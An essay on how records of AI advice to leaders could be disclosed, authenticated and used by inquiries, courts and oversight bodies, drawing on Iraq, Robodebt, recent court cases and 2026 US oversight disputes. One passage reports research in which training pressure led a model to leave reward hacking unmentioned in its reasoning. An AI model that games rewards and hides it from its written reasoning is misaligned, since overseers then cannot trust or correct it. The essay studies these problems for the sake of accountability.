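Journalists have obtained officials' conversations with chatbots through public-records laws. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT prompts by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. His department refused a first request because it covered both personal and official use, then granted one limited to official use. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant.

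Later that year, reporters for Cascade PBS and the radio station KNKX obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from city officials in Everett and Bellingham, Washington. Staff had used ChatGPT for speeches, policy documents and letters to residents. In one conversation, a Bellingham employee asked for contract requirements that would exclude a particular competitor, a request that would not have appeared in the finished contract documents.

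Both releases concerned routine business. A request for a leader's questions to an AI about a planned strike would fall under exemptions for defence, security and foreign relations. In the United States, it would fail before those exemptions were considered, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the president's immediate staff or the National Security Council. The public can request presidential records only once a president has been out of office for five years, and the president can close some categories for 12. If a president's term ends in January 2029, requests can begin in January 2034 at the earliest, and in January 2041 for closed material. Classified records can stay secret for longer.

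The records a president can close to the public include confidential advice between the president and "the President's advisers". Congress wrote this with people in mind. If an AI adviser is not legally an adviser, its answers might become public seven years before a general's memo on the same strike. A future White House would surely argue that the president's questions reveal confidential deliberation whether a person or an AI answers them.

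Congress, courts and the sitting president can seek records earlier. But in the ship case, the public learned about the chatbot from four anonymous sources. The Pentagon told Ornedo that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports. Three senators have asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

### Privilege

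Even when a record exists and someone with authority asks for it, the government can claim a privilege, a legal right to withhold it. American officials can claim several kinds.

The deliberative-process privilege protects opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision. It doesn't usually protect facts that are separable from them. A model's statement that three ships had left port might be released while its recommendation to strike stayed secret. Chatbots often mix facts and recommendations in a single sentence, so officials could withhold many facts by calling them inseparable from the recommendations.

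Executive privilege gives stronger protection to communications with the president and close advisers. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognised the privilege because advisers who expect publicity may soften what they say, but it still ordered President Nixon to hand over tape recordings for a criminal trial. A language model has no career to protect, so this argument gives little reason to withhold its answers. The case for withholding the president's questions is much stronger, because they may contain half-formed fears and bad ideas. A judge could release the answers and withhold the questions, but an answer usually reveals most of the question.

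The state-secrets privilege covers information whose disclosure would endanger national security. It can be nearly impossible to overcome, and courts often accept the government's word. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment aboard. Records of AI advice in a crisis would often contain real secrets, such as intercepts retrieved by the model. They might also contain an embarrassing mistake, and an outsider could not tell which the government was protecting.

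In February 2026, two US courts reached different results on whether a litigant's chatbot conversations were protected from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to share data with third parties, and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who was representing herself, treating the chatbot as a tool she had used to prepare her case.

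The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they rested partly on different legal protections and on who was preparing the case. They concerned private litigants and do not bind a court considering a president's records, but they suggest that a president who asks a commercial chatbot whether a strike is legal would have a weak claim to lawyer-client privilege, and that a White House lawyer who used a secure model to draft a legal opinion would have a stronger one.

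### Would disclosure drive the advice underground?

Officials often object that leaders who expect their conversations to be published will stop having them in writing. The Covid inquiry heard some evidence for this. In 2020 a senior Scottish civil servant reminded colleagues in a group chat that their messages could be released under freedom-of-information requests, and told them to make sure they knew where the "clear chat" button was. Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon secretly taped many of their conversations. After the courts forced Nixon to surrender his tapes, no later president is known to have recorded conversations on a similar scale.

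The more systematic evidence that freedom-of-information laws discourage officials from keeping records is weaker. In a 2010 book on the early years of Britain's law, Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover found little sign that it had made officials write less down. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the law in 2012 heard former ministers and senior officials warn of such an effect, but could not conclude with any certainty that it existed. The effect is hard to measure because researchers cannot count records that were never created.

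Another flaw in the objection is that a record can be kept without being published. A government could automatically save and seal every conversation, then open it only to an inquiry or after a fixed number of years. This would protect a minister who wants to ask what "antimatter" means without the question appearing in a newspaper. It would not reassure a leader who fears the inquiry itself, but accountability is partly meant to create that fear.

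The leader's alternative to the chatbot also matters. If a president calls a general instead, the written record is lost, but the general can object during the conversation and remember it afterward. That may be a good exchange. Moving to a private account with automatic deletion leaves neither a record nor a witness. The practical aim is therefore to make the official tool at least as quick and capable as the private one, so that staff have no good excuse for using anything else.

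Anyone with a powerful enough computer can now download a capable open-weight model, one whose developer has published the model itself, and run it offline. No company would then hold a log of the conversation, and archivists would learn of it only if the user disclosed it.

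## How an inquiry or court would use records of AI advice

Two British inquiries into the invasion of Iraq worked out what leaders knew partly by comparing what intelligence officials had told ministers with what ministers told the public. An inquiry into AI advice could similarly compare a model's answers to leaders with what those leaders told the public.

### What the Iraq inquiries compared

In September 2002, Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction. It drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials who weigh secret reports for ministers. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons. A committee under Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, examined the JIC's assessments. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports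 that the committee criticised officials for not making the limits of the intelligence clear.

Butler said the language of the dossier and of Blair himself may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed, RFE/RL reported. He also said the dossier should not have included a claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes. But he found no deliberate attempt to mislead, and the Acronym Institute's summary of his findings describes any blame as "collective". Salon's *The devil's in the detail* (2004) objected that the body of Butler's report did not match these findings and showed a wider gap between Blair's conclusions and the intelligence than an earlier inquiry had revealed. Comparing two texts can show that a warning disappeared, but not who removed it or why.

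John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, separated Blair's beliefs from the advice he had received. In the dossier's foreword, Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The inquiry did not question that he believed this, but the Joint Intelligence Committee had not judged the matter to be beyond doubt. IBTimes UK's *Chilcot report* calls the wording deliberate. A leader can therefore be sincere about a threat and still misreport the advice about it.

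The Chilcot inquiry had unusually good records, including Blair's notes to President George W. Bush and more than 130 records of their conversations, according to Fortune (2016). Public hearings ended in 2011, but the report faced disputes over releasing secret files for years afterwards. City A.M.'s *Chilcot report* quotes Chilcot's conclusion that nobody had challenged the flawed assessments, and somebody should have. An inquiry can only reach a conclusion like this if the records are complete enough to show that nobody asked a question.

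### Tracing a formula back to people

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how investigators can find the people behind an automated system. From 2015 the government used automated calculations to reclaim welfare payments. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and correctly claimed benefits while unemployed for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the system would calculate a debt they did not owe.

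A royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. It found that officials had told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, in early 2015 that the plan would require a change in the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet said it would not. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected this finding. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for the payments, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In 2018, outside lawyers sent officials draft advice that the averaging was unlawful, but the officials never had it finalised.

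The closest parallel in Robodebt to a leader's use of AI is the cabinet paper, which left out a fact that would have changed the discussion. The scheme itself applied a fixed formula and gave no advice, and its victims received letters they could dispute.

The three inquiries asked much the same questions: what decision-makers knew, what they asked, what someone left out, and who could have stopped the decision. In the island strike, the model's answer would show part of what the president could have known, and the prompt would show what the president asked. An inquiry could compare the answer with the aide's summary and see that the summary left out the word "possibly". The log would be little help in finding who could have stopped the strike, because it doesn't mention the engineer who knew about the model's mistakes or the official who never passed on the warning. The inquiry would also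 need their emails.

### What a prompt and an answer can prove

A leader's prompts can show what the leader wanted to hear, but the whole sequence is better evidence than any single prompt. "What are these ships doing?" leaves the answer open, while "Give me the strongest case for striking before dawn" does not. Yet a careful president might send the second prompt and then ask for the strongest case against a strike.

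A record of the AI's answer shows what the leader was told, but not whether the leader read it all, believed it or acted because of it. Investigators have to infer this from what happened before and after. If staff had drafted the order for a military strike before anyone consulted the model, the advice may have changed nothing. If the leader had been leaning towards waiting, read the answer and then ordered the strike, the advice probably mattered.

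*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a Delaware court opinion, describes how the South Korean company Krafton bought a video game studio and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. When forecasts suggested that a new game would trigger a large payment, Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT for help. It first answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel, but later produced a plan for putting pressure on the studio's leaders, which included controlling the studio's access to its publishing platform.

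Kim deleted a relevant conversation, but he had described the answer to a colleague in a Slack message and forwarded the plan to another. The judge could therefore compare the plan with what Krafton did over the next month, and found that the company had followed most of it. Krafton locked the studio out of the platform, appealed directly to its fans and dismissed its three leaders, supposedly for planning to release the game too early. In court, Krafton gave other reasons for the dismissals, but the judge rejected them as pretexts.

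A detailed plan with several unusual steps is easier to match to later events than a recommendation to strike a ship, which a general might also have made. The court also only had to find its account more likely than not to be true, whereas a criminal court would need much stronger proof. The court could read Kim's messages to colleagues, but a president might claim privilege to keep similar messages secret. Still, the case shows that deleting a conversation may not hide the AI's advice if the user has discussed it with others.

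### Proving that a log is genuine

Anyone can make up a conversation with a chatbot, and a language model can write a convincing one in seconds. A leader's opponents could forge a damaging log, and a leader could dismiss a real log as a forgery, much as Trump did with the images from Minab.

The best protection against tampering is a second copy of the log held by someone with no reason to change it, such as the company that ran the model. A digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from a file, also helps because changing even one letter of the file almost certainly changes the code. If a government system stored the fingerprint on the night of the strike, investigators could check whether anyone had edited the log since. If the fingerprint was made a year later, they couldn't use it to detect edits made during that year.

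Even a genuine log shows only which account was used, and several aides may share a president's account. Investigators would have to use witnesses, door records or the content of the messages to establish who was typing.

American federal courts set a fairly low bar for authenticating evidence. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must produce enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party claims. A party can authenticate a computer's output under Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that the system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, which examines how courts have used the rule since 2020, discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. The difference matters for AI advice because a genuine log can contain a false warning, which may be what the sailors' families want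 to prove.

The committee that drafts these rules is also considering a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. Under one version, a party who alleges that AI fabricated an item must first offer some evidence, and the other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic. This would stop a leader from discrediting a log merely by calling it fake.

### Running the model again

An inquiry can ask an AI model the same question again, whereas it cannot repeat a meeting with a human adviser. Jonathan Schopf, a New York judge, tried this with Microsoft Copilot in 2024 in a dispute over a family trust. An expert witness had used Copilot to check his estimate of the trust's losses but could not recall his prompt, according to eDiscovery Today's *Judge Used Copilot to Check Expert's Work, Got 3 Different Answers* (2024). Schopf asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund in 2004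 would have been worth in 2021. On three computers, Copilot gave answers of about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000.

These answers differ by only about 0.3%, but Schopf took the variation as a reason to doubt Copilot as a source of evidence. He also noted that nobody had offered any evidence of Copilot's reliability. For a leader, the variation could matter far more. If a model's estimate of the risk of invasion is close to the level at which it recommends force, a slight variation may change its advice from waiting to striking.

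Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it replied that experts should always verify them. That was sensible advice but poor evidence, since the program produced it the same way as the calculations. An inquiry that asked a model why it had recommended the island strike would have the same problem, because the answer would be newly generated text rather than a record of how the model reached its recommendation.

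To re-run a conversation fairly, an investigator needs a full record of it and the original version of the model. Even then, the answer may change because of small differences in how servers do the calculations. Companies also withdraw old models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An investigator would still need access to those weights, and working versions of the search tools and other software the model used.

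Using a newer model instead would introduce hindsight. If its developers had trained it on news reports about the island strike, its answers might reflect the fact that the ships were looking for a ferry. Letting the old model search today's internet would cause the same problem.

Hindsight can also bias investigators. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those he told nothing about the outcome. Investigators who know about the ferry may similarly think the president should have seen the mistake at once. To reduce this bias, an inquiry could give the president's file, as it stood at two in the morning, to analysts who don't know what happened next.

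### Asking five times and keeping one answer

A record can be genuine and still mislead because other answers are missing. Suppose a model recommends a strike with probability q each time someone asks, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of getting at least one such recommendation in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If the model recommends a strike in 30% of runs, a president who asks five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of getting at least one such recommendation. The table compares this model with one that recommends a strike in 90% of runs. All the numbers are invented.

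| Times asked | Chance of at least one "strike" answer from the 30% model | Chance from the 90% model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 66% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 97% | nearly 100% |

An inquiry that finds one saved answer recommending a strike will want to know whether the model generally favoured one. If the president asked only once, the answer is useful evidence that it did, because a model that recommends a strike 90% of the time is three times as likely to give that answer as one that recommends it 30% of the time. If the president asked five times and kept a favourable answer, the first model is only about 1.2 times as likely as the second to have produced one. The saved answer, though authentic, is then almost no evidence of the model's general view.

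A full log would reveal this immediately. On average, it would contain three or four answers from the 30% model that did not recommend a strike, and it would show whether the president had read them before choosing the one that did.

Re-running the model would reveal less. If investigators ran the original model 200 times, they would expect about 60 recommendations to strike, and their estimate of the true rate would usually be within about six percentage points, enough to show that the saved answer was untypical. But a president who asked only once would also have a 30% chance of getting a "strike" answer. If the inquiry had thought it equally likely that the president asked once or five times, the saved answer would raise the probability of five times from 50% to about 73%. This is a reason to look for the rest of the log, but it doesn't prove that anyone hid unfavourable answers.

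The runs are not independent if the president repeats the question in the same conversation, because the model then processes its earlier answers along with the question and may treat the repetition as a request for a different answer. The chance of a favourable answer could then rise faster than the formula predicts.

A careful leader might also ask five times to check whether the answer is stable, and would then tell colleagues that only one answer in five had recommended a strike. The log would show the repeated questions, but the inquiry would need the briefing or the meeting minutes to know whether the president had shared all five answers.

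### Reasons that may not explain the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a record of this reasoning may be an incomplete or wrong account of why a model recommended a strike. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. The share of these shortcuts that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

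References to hacking in the model's written reasoning fell by 61% over the training run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. An investigator who had only the reasoning would have thought the behaviour was becoming rarer. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model mentioned its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests training pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

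These percentages show that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that affected its answer. The island president's model might cite the ships' formation and radio silence when it was also responding to the president's remark that the country could not look weak again. The percentages describe shortcuts in one unusual training run, so they don't measure how often the reasons a model gives a president are false.

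Investigators could test whether a remark in the conversation influenced the model's advice by running the original conversation 200 times, then another 200 times with only that remark deleted. If recommendations to strike fell from 30% to 12%, the remark had influenced the model, whether or not the model's reasoning mentioned it.

Human advisers also give reasons that don't explain their choices. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why they had chosen it. A preserved model is easier to investigate than a person in this respect, because investigators can run it 200 times with one remark deleted.

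When an inquiry is judging the leader, it matters less if the reasons a model gave had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Those reasons are still part of what the president was told. The president read about the ships' formation and could have asked the navy to confirm it.

### Rules for machine-generated evidence

American courts normally test expert opinions before a jury hears them. Under Rule 702, the opinion must help the jury, rest on enough facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A party might avoid this test by offering a machine's output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to such output, except when it comes from simple instruments such as thermometers, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

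How a court treated AI advice would depend largely on what a party wanted to prove. If the sailors' families offered the model's answer to show what the president had read, its accuracy would not be the issue, and Rule 707 would probably not apply. If the president's lawyers offered the same answer as proof that a landing was likely, they would be using the model as an expert witness, and the court should test its reliability. A human expert would normally explain a re-run of the model, so Rule 702 would already cover it.

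The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. It then heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Meeting Agenda*, 2026). A year later it revised the draft but recommended no action for now, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). It also planned an October symposium on whether the courts need Rules 707 and 901(c) (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*).

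LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant. Proskauer describes other objections, including the cost of hiring experts to analyse complex systems. The objection most relevant to leaders' decisions is that Rule 707 would apply only when the party offering the evidence admits that AI produced it. A government that presented the report on the Chinese ship's cargo as an ordinary intelligence product might not know that the rule applied.

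New York's state courts use a different test, based on whether experts in the field generally accept a method. In the trust case, Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that there should be a hearing on whether it meets this test. His decision binds few other judges, but a disclosure duty would help with AI text that is no longer labeled.

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This became notorious after the Post Office relied on its faulty Horizon accounting system to prosecute people who ran local branches, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It would make little sense for a language model, which can produce a false answer while working as its developers intended.

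The bodies most likely to examine a leader's decision, such as royal commissions and parliamentary committees, often aren't bound by strict rules of evidence. They can consider almost anything and decide how much weight to give it. This helps when the only record of the AI's advice is a colleague's message describing it. But if someone puts the leader's question to the AI again, there may be no requirement to check whether the new answer is a reliable guide to the original advice before the press reports it.

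### When a human adviser leaves better evidence

Leaders receive much of their human advice orally. The Independent reported that Butler criticised the "informality" of decision-making under Blair, who relied on oral presentations that ministers could not study in advance. People at the same meeting can later disagree about what the adviser recommended, and after a disaster each has a reason to remember the version that suits them.

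The legal case for war in Iraq depended on Iraq having committed further serious breaches of its disarmament obligations. In March 2003 the attorney general's office asked Blair to confirm that it had, and Blair's office did so. Thirteen years later, the Iraq Inquiry could not establish precisely how he had reached that view. If Blair had asked a chatbot and someone had kept the log, the inquiry would at least have known what he asked and what it answered.

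Human advisers can also leave evidence that nobody requested. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned that month because she believed that invading without a further UN resolution would be unlawful, and said so in her resignation letter. An adviser can keep private notes, answer questions under oath and describe how the leader reacted to a warning. A model's conversation log contains the leader's reaction only if the leader typed it.

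AI advice would leave better evidence than human advice of what a leader asked and was told, if the leader used the model directly and someone preserved the full log. The evidence would be better still if investigators could also run the original model. Careful note-taking can remove much of this advantage, as the Iraq Inquiry's records of Blair's conversations with Bush show. A human adviser is also usually a better witness than a log to whether the leader understood the advice, took it seriously or had already decided.

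An inquiry would have the weakest evidence if an aide had copied a model's answer into a briefing and nobody had kept the conversation. The aide could not explain how the model had concluded, for example, that ships were about to attack, and might not remember the prompt. If the aide had written the assessment alone, the inquiry could at least ask for the aide's reasons.

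## Oversight by legislatures and intelligence watchdogs

Public inquiries usually begin years after a disaster, but intelligence committees, inspectors general and government lawyers can ask questions while a leader is still in office, and sometimes before the leader acts. Voters can't see secret decisions, so they rely on these overseers to examine them.

### Who checks a secret decision

In the United States, the House and the Senate each have an intelligence committee whose members can read classified material. Before the CIA carries out a covert action, the president must sign a written finding that the action is necessary, and must normally report the finding to both committees. In extraordinary cases, the president can limit the report to eight congressional leaders.

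Government lawyers usually get involved earlier, when officials ask whether a planned operation is legal. An inspector general works inside a department but investigates it independently. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand the department's records and subpoena documents from its contractors. The defense secretary can halt an investigation to protect national security, but must tell Congress why. No inspector general oversees the president or the National Security Council.

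Congress and the courts are weaker checks on the executive branch than they look. In March 2026, Ashley Deeks told an audience that members of Congress rely on the executive for information, according to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026). Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, and then tend to defer to the executive.

These weaknesses are older than AI. In 1964 the White House reported that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. The attack had not taken place, but Congress gave President Johnson open-ended authority to use force in Vietnam. In autumn 2025 American forces were striking boats that the government accused of smuggling drugs. According to a release from the Senate Armed Services Committee, its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, and its senior Democrat, Jack Reed, sent Hegseth letters asking for the military orders and legal reasoning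 behind the strikes. Two laws already required congressional oversight of such orders. American forces had carried out 12 strikes by the time the senators made their letters public, according to Roll Call (2025).

The Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of the boat strikes in May 2026, when they had killed nearly 200 people. The review's stated aim was to determine whether the military had followed its six-phase targeting process, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* (2026). Checking this is useful, but a military can follow its own procedure in a campaign that is unlawful or unwise.

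### The double black box

Deeks argues that AI will make all of this harder. The argument, which she summarises in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, runs roughly as follows:

1. National security decisions are secret, so the public depends on committees, judges, inspectors general, government lawyers and whistleblowers to check them.
2. Secrecy limits these overseers too, because the officials they oversee control much of the information.
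3. Officials increasingly act on recommendations from AI systems whose workings neither users nor programmers can fully follow.
4. So an overseer who gets past the secrecy may find that the officials inside cannot fully explain the decision either.

*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes how AI makes oversight harder for particular overseers. A lawyer can ask a policymaker which facts mattered to a recommendation, but will struggle to learn which factors influenced a model's output or what data a contractor used to train it. Engineers make some of the choices that lawyers and policymakers used to make, such as which outcomes a system should prioritise. Even without AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that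 supervises their use.

In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) highlights the point that Congress might not learn whether intelligence officials had used AI to produce a key report, and so might not know which incidents to investigate. The false report about the Chinese ship supports this point, since the public learned of the chatbot's role only from anonymous sources.

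Deeks calls the result "double unaccountability". Outsiders already struggle to find out which agency made a mistake, and with AI, developers, trainers and contractors could also be responsible. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to the contractors.

The argument is strong on secrecy but weaker on opacity, at least for AI advice to leaders. To judge whether the island president acted sensibly, an overseer mostly needs the question put to the model, its answer, the documents behind that answer and whatever officials knew about the model's errors. None of this requires understanding how the model works internally. In the ship case, the missing fact was that a chatbot had written the finding. Opacity matters more when an overseer asks why the model made the error and whether it will do so again.

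Filler goes further, arguing that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than from the technology. On this view, leaders are tempted to use machine outputs as a "moral car wash", so that violence feels technically authorised instead of personally theirs. Filler is right that institutions choose whether to label, log and test. But an agency could do all three and still have no access to a contractor's training data, so an overseer couldn't get that data from the agency.

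### Reasons of the leader's own

The double black box is about what overseers can find out, whereas Bianca Baggiarini, a researcher at Deakin University in Australia, is concerned with whether citizens can regard a decision to go to war as legitimate. Baggiarini (2024) considers it misguided to call for more transparent algorithms, as many critics of opaque AI do, because algorithmic reasoning promises precise knowledge and efficient decisions while concealing things through "in-visibility, anonymity, and fragmentation".

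The island strike could illustrate all of these. Citizens never see the model's assessment, no named analyst answers for it, and engineers, officials and aides each did part of the work that produced it. Publishing the model's code would change none of that. In a policy brief in Erskine's collection, Baggiarini therefore recommends that governments accompany any technical transparency with social and political transparency. This seems right, because explaining how a neural network works doesn't answer a citizen who wants to know why the country is at war.

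Baggiarini predicts that AI-enabled decisions are likely to undermine democratic legitimacy. Much of the reasoning would also apply to a war that a leader justified with human intelligence, which citizens can't see and which comes from many unnamed people. The argument is specific to AI only if AI makes this problem noticeably worse, and nobody has yet measured whether it does.

Deeks argues that it is harder to force the executive to give reasons when its AI systems don't readily show how they reached a result. A stronger version of this claim is that a leader who follows a model has no reasons of their own to give the public.

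The strong claim is false if the leader has checked the advice. Suppose the model rates a landing as highly likely and cites a radar track, and the president has the navy confirm the track. The president can then cite it too. Presidents have always learned their reasons from advisers, and a reason can be the president's own even if someone else mentioned it first.

A leader who cannot check an AI model's advice may still have a reason to trust it. People can reasonably cancel a boat trip because of a forecast they couldn't have produced, since forecasts are usually right. Similarly, a president could explain that the model had correctly identified 95 of 100 naval movements in tests. Citizens can decide whether that was good enough, provided the government publishes the test results.

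But no test record can establish that an island is worth a war, or that the risk of waiting justifies forty deaths. If a president answers these questions with "the model recommended it", the public can still ask why the model's recommendation should settle the matter. The strong claim is true of a president who has nothing to add.

Language models can also create the opposite problem, too many reasons. Within seconds a model can write a persuasive speech full of reasons the president never considered before giving the order. Follow-up questions are a better test of the president's actual reasoning than a prepared statement. A committee could ask what would have changed the president's mind, or why the president decided against telephoning the neighbouring government. British prime ministers face questions in Parliament almost every week it sits, but American presidents hardly ever testify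 before Congress.

### What American overseers did in 2026

After the Minab strike, Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether the military had used AI, including the Maven system, to identify the school as a target. They also asked whether a person had verified the target and at what point humans reviewed AI output, according to Common Dreams. These are good questions because complete records could answer them with names and times.

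In March, Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators wrote instead to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft about the possible failures of AI in defence (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A vendor may hold information that the Pentagon won't release, but its contract may forbid it to share that information, and it may not want to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

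In September Warner, Reed and Chris Coons went further, asking Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the Minab strike and the report on the Chinese ship. IANS reports that they also wanted investigators to look for other significant, undisclosed failures of AI-enabled targeting and to publish more of their findings. The senators wrote that the agencies had put speed and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

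The search for undisclosed failures is the most valuable part of this request because it doesn't require Congress to know already what went wrong. The letter's premises are less secure because it relied on press reports. It describes Minab as a case of an AI platform using outdated data but doesn't establish how much the platform contributed. All three senators belong to the minority party and could not compel an investigation. By early December, no inspector general was known to have answered publicly.

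A broader review of the Iran war was already under way. Federal law requires a lead inspector general for any overseas contingency operation that lasts more than 60 days (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war*). The lead for this war was chosen after a senator asked about it. The inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development would review the war together (Brest, 2026, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*). They could examine how staff used AI, but their remit covers the whole war.

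The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed how the Pentagon manages AI in general and reported in October that the department had counted 378 uses of AI as of February. The Pentagon's chief AI office, which oversees the responsible use of AI, moved down the hierarchy in August 2025. It used to report to the deputy defense secretary and is now under the official in charge of research and engineering. The GAO recommended that the office decide who does what in its forum for resolving problems and how often the forum meets.

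*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of ten authorised positions for overseeing responsible AI by February. Three people can hardly examine 378 uses of AI closely, and the list of those uses may not include an aide's request for a chatbot to improve a briefing.

### The end of Memorandum 25

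The senators also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. The memorandum had required agencies to inventory each year their national security AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety. It had also required AI oversight staff to report annually to the heads of their agencies and, as far as practicable, to publish unclassified versions of those reports.

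The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance in June of that year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum an outdated document that burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objects that the replacement pays lip service to rights and gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them.

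Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, took a milder view for the Council on Foreign Relations. He saw more continuity than change, and welcomed the emphasis on a human chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the soldier. But he doubted that people would trust this White House to carry it out.

The accountability clause makes "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" accountable for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. But it doesn't mention the president or the quality of advice about going to war. A chain of command is also a poor substitute for outside oversight, because people at each level answer to the superior who may have ordered the mistake.

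Nothing required agencies to publish the old inventories, so the public lost little without them, but inspectors general lost a list of systems to examine. Even a perfect inventory would have listed systems rather than conversations, so it could not have shown what a president asked. The new memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy with its own reporting requirements, which could restore some of what overseers lost.

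### New rules for complaints

Inspectors general often depend on insiders to tell them when something goes wrong. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and many others in January 2025. That September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the office had been "weaponized" and ordered changes to how the military handles complaints.

House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to Hegseth objecting to rules under which officials would have seven working days to assess whether a complaint was credible. Investigators would have to send the person under investigation a written update, including next steps, every 14 days. They generally could not take up a complaint made more than a year after the event unless there was compelling new evidence. A separate memo showed an intention to end anonymous complaints.

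This is the critics' account, and the letter asks how widely the new rules apply. Fast decisions and some notice are also fair to people who are falsely accused. But the rules suit AI advice badly. Someone who is told every two weeks what investigators plan to do next has time to delete a chatbot conversation. A year may be too short when nothing in a report shows that a model played a role in it. An analyst who knows that a commander relied on an invented fact may prefer to stay anonymous, and could go to a journalist if the official channel doesn't allow anonymity.

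### Reports to Congress, written by AI

Legislators also learn about the military from reports that the law requires it to write. The number of these reports rose from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described having AI draft such a report from a pile of papers. He said it took five hours, compared with the 200 hours staff would need.

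Another official, Jacob Glassman, had told a short-staffed team to write a required report with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. A week later, the team called the result its best report in five years, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). The team was judging its own work, and Glassman didn't identify the report. The article also says it is unclear how the Pentagon checks these reports for accuracy.

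The practice is defensible because the Pentagon has long struggled to deliver reports on time, many of them cover routine subjects, and an expert-corrected draft delivered on time is more useful than a late one. If staff spent even a quarter of the 195 saved hours checking drafts, accuracy might improve.

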